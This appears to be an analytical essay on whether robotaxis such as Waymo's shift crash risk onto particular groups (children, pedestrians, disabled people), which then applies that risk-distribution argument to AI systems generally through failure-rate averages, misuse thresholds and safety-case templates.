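Empty driving also adds traffic. *How Would For-Hire Autonomous Vehicles Impact NYC?*, a report by the street-safety group Open Plans and a Hunter College research programme, concludes that replacing New York's ride-hail cars with robotaxis would increase vehicle miles. Streetsblog (2026) objected that Waymos have not replaced the dangerous car trips. Anthony Perez, a Waymo policy manager, answered that the company wants people to leave their own cars at home.

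Waymo argues that total vehicle miles would have to grow by more than 80 per cent before an 80 per cent fall in the crash rate stopped being a net benefit. The arithmetic is wrong, and it understates the company's case when robotaxis replace human driving. If they crash at a fifth of the human rate, they would have to drive five times as many miles as they replace to cause the same number of crashes. But if they replace bus rides or walking, every mile they drive adds risk for people outside the car, and per-mile crash rates don't show which kind of trip they replace.

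The New York report also challenged Waymo's baseline. Robotaxis there would replace professional drivers, so the report compared Waymo's national record with that of the city's taxis and ride-hail cars. It found that Waymo's rate of crashes causing death or serious injury was 1.5 times as high (Nessen, 2026, *Are Waymo robotaxis actually safer than NYC Uber and taxi drivers?*), but the figure rested on only three Waymo crashes. *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?* (Miller, 2026) describes one of them. A Tesla travelling at 98 miles an hour hit a line of cars at a red light in San Francisco, killing someone in a car that was pushed into an empty Waymo.

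The authors retracted the safety analysis within days because of discrepancies in the city's crash data. The current version of their report describes Waymo's preliminary record as encouraging but still calls for a comparison with professional drivers. Such a comparison seems reasonable, and Vital City, a New York policy journal, regards the question as open. Waymo says no public data on taxi or ride-hail crashes and mileage would support it across a wide range of outcomes.

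Waymo's comparisons do not separate children from adults or identify disabled people. NHTSA's form records only the most severe injury in each crash, which also rules out the per-person measure that Koopman wants. Still, Waymo's small total of pedestrian crashes limits how badly a large group can have fared. If children make up a tenth of the pedestrians whom human drivers injure, about nine of the 93 expected pedestrian crashes would involve a child, more than Waymo's total of seven. On the lower IIHS baseline of 23, this reasoning works only for groups that make up nearly a third or more of injured pedestrians. It doesn't work for a group as small as wheelchair users, whose expected number of crashes may be below one.

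The evidence on deaths is also limited. Waymo has now driven more than the 222 million miles needed for a comparison with the national death rate, but that figure assumes no deaths, and the San Francisco crash was fatal. Waymo says it does not yet have enough miles to compare fatal crashes in its cities. It reports three crashes with a serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had about 58.

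### School buses and a schoolchild

The clearest candidate for what Koopman calls a risk hot spot is the risk to children near schools. American drivers must stop for a school bus flashing its red lights. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo acknowledged that its cars sometimes stopped or began to stop for such a bus, then drove on before the lights went off or the stop arm folded back. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the corrected software.

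According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), Austin's school district documented 19 school-bus violations, including one in which a car set off while a student was crossing, and Atlanta's schools recorded six. NHTSA found that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished the update, and in November 2026 it opened an inquiry into 2,895 vehicles to determine why. Waymo says it has had no school-bus citation since March 2026, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées* (2026).

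One incident shows why a software update may not be enough. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal accident investigator, gave preliminary findings in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up students. The car sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan, who wrongly answered "No" when asked whether this was a school bus with active signals. The car then drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody was hurt.

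Those five vehicles make it hard to say that Waymo is worse than human drivers at obeying school-bus laws. Nobody has published a human rate of school-bus violations per mile to compare with the 25 that the two districts recorded. The pattern is evidence of a recurring driving error, but it does not yet show that the risk to children has risen. NHTSA does not need a human baseline, because its recall inquiry is about whether Waymo fixed a defect. A low injury rate elsewhere does not offset the defect, so American recall practice already treats some behaviour in roughly the way Koopman recommends.

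Eleven days later, an empty Waymo hit a nine-year-old girl near her school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. According to the NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), she got out of a car in a queue and crossed quickly between two stopped vehicles. The Waymo, which had just dropped off a passenger at the school, was approaching at 17 miles an hour and braked before hitting her. The speed limit was 25, though a 15-mile-an-hour zone ended about 40 feet before the point of impact.

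The NTSB has not determined a probable cause. NHTSA is also investigating whether the car showed appropriate caution, noting that other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby. A careful driver might have gone more slowly than the speed limit past a school at drop-off time, so keeping to the limit does not settle the question. But one collision does not establish a pattern, and grouping it with the school-bus violations means choosing the shared feature after the event. Investigators can avoid this by testing whether the cars slow down enough when children may be hidden behind parked vehicles.

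### The test in British law

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the transport secretary to write a statement of safety principles. These principles should aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and to make Britain's roads safer than they would be without these vehicles.

Comparing the vehicles with careful drivers is a stricter test than any in Waymo's published record, which compares them with the average driver. Goodall estimates that careful drivers have about a third fewer crashes than average, so the 68 per cent reduction that Teoh and colleagues found would leave a comfortable margin. The aim of safer roads is a form of positive risk balance for the whole country. It concerns the overall effect of using the vehicles, so it can take account of added traffic.

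Neither aim specifies how risk should be divided among road users, so the Law Commissions' condition on identifiable groups binds companies only if ministers include it in the principles. To enforce it for disabled people, a regulator would need to know which victims were disabled, and Waymo's published comparisons do not include that information.

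## The same argument applied to other AI systems

Koopman developed his argument for cars and has gradually extended it to other machines. In *Redefining Safety*, Koopman and Widen suggested that their definitions "might inform autonomous system safety more broadly". A year later, *Understanding self-driving vehicle safety* (Koopman, 2025) described his framework as "applicable to all autonomous systems". His 2025 book covers embodied AI, meaning machine learning that acts on the physical world, as in household robots and smart medical devices. In *Embodied AI Safety*, a talk about the book, he extended his multi-constraint approach to these systems. By June 2026 he was including humanoid robots and anything else with AI "that can affect the outside world", as James reported in *Testing alone is not enough to improve embodied AI safety* (2026).

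In these systems, a computer replaces a person who used to exercise judgement and answer for mistakes. In *Just Turn Off All the Computers*, an episode of the engineering podcast *Embedded*, Koopman said he would judge an AI system case by case, asking whether a careful and competent human would have done better. One of his examples is a robotaxi that develops a fault and stops in front of a fire station. Stopping avoids a crash but puts anyone waiting for a fire engine in more danger. A careful driver could usually have moved another 20 feet, so the car fails the test however good its crash record is.

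Judging case by case stops good results elsewhere from hiding a failure, but it can condemn a system that saves lives. Suppose that software for reading scans misses ten tumours that a careful radiologist would have found, and finds a hundred that the radiologist would have missed. Each of the ten misses counts as a failure, although patients overall are much better off. There is also no risk transfer unless those ten patients share something that made them predictable in advance. Koopman himself called the standard an "unsatisfactory feeling conclusion".

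He also wants manufacturers to be liable for an AI system's negligence, as people are for their own. He argued that victims currently have to sue over a product defect, which is too expensive unless the loss exceeds roughly one to ten million dollars. Negligence liability would particularly help people who never chose to use the system, because their claims would not depend on how many other people it had helped.

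Most of Koopman's examples are physical machines. He did recommend a hazard analysis to anyone using a chatbot, but his concern was false answers and bored reviewers, not one group gaining at another's expense. *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2022) comes closer to applying the objection to AI in general. It lists shifts in the distribution of risk among the main ethical problems with AI, including cases where a system is beneficial overall but its risks fall disproportionately on vulnerable users. The objection also seems to apply to test scores and misuse thresholds, though neither Koopman nor Porter's group takes it that far.

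### Average failure rates

Developers commonly summarise a model's test performance as one number, the share of cases it gets right or wrong. Koopman told Embedded that 99 per cent accuracy is great for machine learning but leaves "six more nines to go" where lives are at stake. Taken literally, that means cutting failures from one in a hundred to one in a hundred million. He objects that the average failure rate is too high, but an average can also fall while failures become more frequent for a minority.

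Suppose an update cuts a model's failure rate from 1 per cent to 0.4 per cent in 99 per cent of cases, but raises it from 1 per cent to 5 per cent in the rest. The numbers are invented. In a million cases, the failures would be:

| | Cases | Failures before | Failures after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cases | 990,000 | 9,900 | 3,960 |
| Unusual cases | 10,000 | 100 | 500 |
| All cases | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 4,460 |

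The average failure rate falls from 1 per cent to about 0.45 per cent, so the update looks like a large improvement, even though the failure rate in the unusual cases rises fivefold. The rate in those cases could have risen to about 60 per cent before the average got worse.

Whether the update transfers risk depends on who asks the unusual questions. If everyone asks one about one time in a hundred, and all failures are equally harmful, everyone is better off after the update. But if the unusual questions all come from the same people, such as speakers of a language with little training data, those people are worse off.

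A low enough average failure rate protects small groups. If a group accounts for a share s of cases and the average failure rate is p, the group's own rate can be at most p/s, which it reaches only if every failure falls on that group. With an average of 0.45 per cent and a group that accounts for 1 per cent of cases, the limit is 45 per cent, which is too high to protect the group. To guarantee that the group was no worse off than at the original failure rate of 1 per cent, the average would have to fall to 0.01 per cent. If the average met Koopman's standard of one failure in a hundred million, the group's rate could not exceed one in a million.

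Short of that, developers have to measure the group separately. A random test of 1,000 cases would include about ten of the unusual ones, and a model that fails on 5 per cent of such cases would still have a 60 per cent chance of getting all ten right. But a developer who knows what to look for can write 300 such cases, which should produce about 15 failures instead of three. This is much easier than on the road, where Waymo's breakdown by type of road user depends on real crashes and the company cannot generate more data on demand to improve the estimate.

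### Benefits and marginal risk

Totals also matter when a company weighs a system's benefits against its harms. Koopman's objection to risking lives now for uncertain benefits later applies to other AI systems as well as cars. Porter and colleagues argue similarly about AI in general, quoting Hansson's view that "real risks cannot be traded for hypothetical benefits". This objection weakens as evidence of the benefits accumulates, but the objection about distribution remains because the people who benefit may still be different from the people who are harmed.

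Another comparison is marginal risk, the risk that a model adds beyond what people could already do without it. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, quote a Google DeepMind threshold for models that would significantly help a non-expert to develop known biological threats, "compared to other means". These other means are the baseline, as human drivers are in positive risk balance. The paper quotes the threshold to make a different point, that the model cannot cause this harm on its own because someone also needs hostile intent and the resources to act on its output.

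Such a threshold is stricter than positive risk balance in one respect. It covers a single kind of harm, so if crossing it triggers safeguards regardless of the model's benefits, it works like one of Koopman's safety constraints. Its baseline is a weakness, however, because if "other means" includes models already on the market, each new model can pass as long as it adds only a little to the risk from the last. Ten releases that each raised the risk by 10 per cent would multiply it by about 2.6.

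In cybersecurity, another area of misuse that Habli and colleagues mention, risk could shift onto people who do not use the AI system. A model that finds flaws in software helps both the attackers who exploit them and the defenders who repair them. A bank with a large security team might become safer, while a clinic with old software and nobody to update it becomes an easier target, exposing patients who may never have used the model. Counting AI-assisted attacks would not establish the net effect, because an attack that a repair prevented leaves no record, and it is often unclear whether an attacker would have succeeded without AI. Even a reliable estimate of the net effect would not show whether clinics were worse off.

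### Including distribution in a safety case

Britain's nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, after the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, by Feakins, Habli and Morgan, reports that safety cases now feature in the safety policies of leading AI developers. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists comparative arguments among the types that AI safety cases use. Positive risk balance would be a comparative argument, and a developer could add a separate argument about who bears the risk.

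Porter and colleagues offer a template for applying the argument to other AI systems. Its central claim is that nobody affected could reasonably reject the decision to deploy the system. The developer lists the groups that benefit, with the kind, likelihood and importance of each benefit. The developer also lists the groups that bear a risk of harm and the people whose autonomy the system restricts, for example by misleading them or denying them a chance to opt out. The developer has to keep monitoring benefits and hazards for as long as the system is in use.

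The developer then compares the lists. No group may bear risk without any benefit, and a group that bears risk for a minimal benefit must receive a larger benefit or some compensation. The system also may not unduly restrict the autonomy of anyone who bears risk. Porter and colleagues provisionally assume that deploying the system would be unacceptable if changes to it or its surroundings cannot remove these problems. The developer also checks whether the system would entrench existing inequalities. Finally, experts from several disciplines meet the affected groups, or their representatives, and adjust the plan until nobody has to make an unpalatable compromise. An independent participant, such as an ethicist, joins them to stop the most powerful parties from dominating.

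Porter and colleagues illustrate the template with an imaginary robotaxi service that runs from a city's main railway station. Pedestrians must gain something from it, such as safer streets or cleaner air, and taxi drivers who might lose their jobs must get a benefit or meaningful compensation. The parties might agree only if the council publishes air-quality data, the streets are modified to protect vulnerable pedestrians, and the drivers get retraining.

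Koopman's hypothetical in which pedestrian deaths double would fail under the template, at least if pedestrians got nothing in return. But because the template counts cleaner air as a benefit, a company might be able to use it to offset a small rise in physical risk, a trade-off the European experts ruled out in 2020. The result is also less clear for the example with unusual cases. If the people who suffer more failures are users who still find the model helpful, they don't bear risk without benefit, and the outcome depends on the final negotiation. Porter and colleagues say the next step is to try the template on real systems, and that methods for measuring several of its entries are not yet clearly defined.

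Habli and colleagues put this ethics argument at the top of a larger safety case, which they call balanced, integrated and grounded, or BIG. Below it, the developer argues that the whole system is safe in its setting, and this argument covers hazards, backups and human oversight. Further arguments cover any model trained for a specific purpose, including the choice of training and test data. Others cover any general-purpose model, with evidence from evaluations, independent audits and deliberate attempts to make it misbehave.

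A system that recommends treatment for sepsis might unnecessarily recommend a drug that raises blood pressure for a patient whose pressure is already high. Engineers respond to this hazard by penalising the model for such recommendations during training. The hazard applies to any patient, but developers could use the same method to trace a higher failure rate among one group of patients back to the data.

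Habli and colleagues complain that safety cases for the most capable general-purpose models focus almost exclusively on dangerous capabilities, in isolation from any particular use. This also makes it hard to assess how risk is distributed, because a developer can't easily list who bears the risk without knowing where people will use the model. Habli and colleagues also acknowledge critics who see little robust evidence that safety cases work, and a risk that they become mere paperwork.

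### Limits of the analogy with vehicles

Miles driven are a common, if imperfect, measure of exposure in road safety. General-purpose AI has no agreed equivalent, and a developer could count users, conversations or completed tasks. The developer also chooses the mix of cases in a test. In the example above, the same update would raise the average failure rate if the unusual cases made up more than about 13 per cent of the test instead of 1 per cent.

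Robotaxi data sometimes lack a measure of exposure as well. Koopman (2025), in *What's Missing From Computer-Based System Safety?*, asks about the redistribution of risk onto vulnerable populations and points to San Francisco's Tenderloin, a small, poor district with 11 of the 74 robotaxi incidents reported by the city's fire department. But the Tenderloin is also one of the busiest places in the country for emergency crews, as Koopman and Widen acknowledge. Without the number of emergency calls and robotaxi trips in each district, we cannot tell whether robotaxis get in firefighters' way at a higher rate there than elsewhere.

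The human baseline is also harder to define. A radiologist is a reasonable comparison for software that reads scans, but no single person answers questions from millions of people or makes the same mistake with all of them at once. Koopman's careful human can serve as a standard for one answer, but not for the combined effect of all the answers.

Affected groups are also harder to list. The victims of a road crash are usually at the scene, whereas someone who loses money to a fraudulent message may never learn that a model wrote it. Porter and colleagues ask whether the list should include miners, the workers who label training data, and future generations. They worry that a narrow list could let a seriously harmful system pass, but that a very long one would make the template hard to use.

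The analogy is weakest for a catastrophe that would kill everyone. Comparing groups adds little because the risk rises for all of them, and the difficulty is calculating the total. A one-in-a-million yearly chance of killing eight billion people comes to 8,000 expected deaths a year, but if the probability is wrong by a factor of ten, the answer could be 800 or 80,000. On one slide, Koopman multiplies a near-zero probability by a catastrophic consequence and gives the result as three question marks. Under his and Widen's definition of risk, a severe enough consequence can be an overriding concern whatever its probability, which in effect makes avoiding it a separate constraint. The argument from consent still applies, because everyone would bear the risk while a few companies decided whether to take it.
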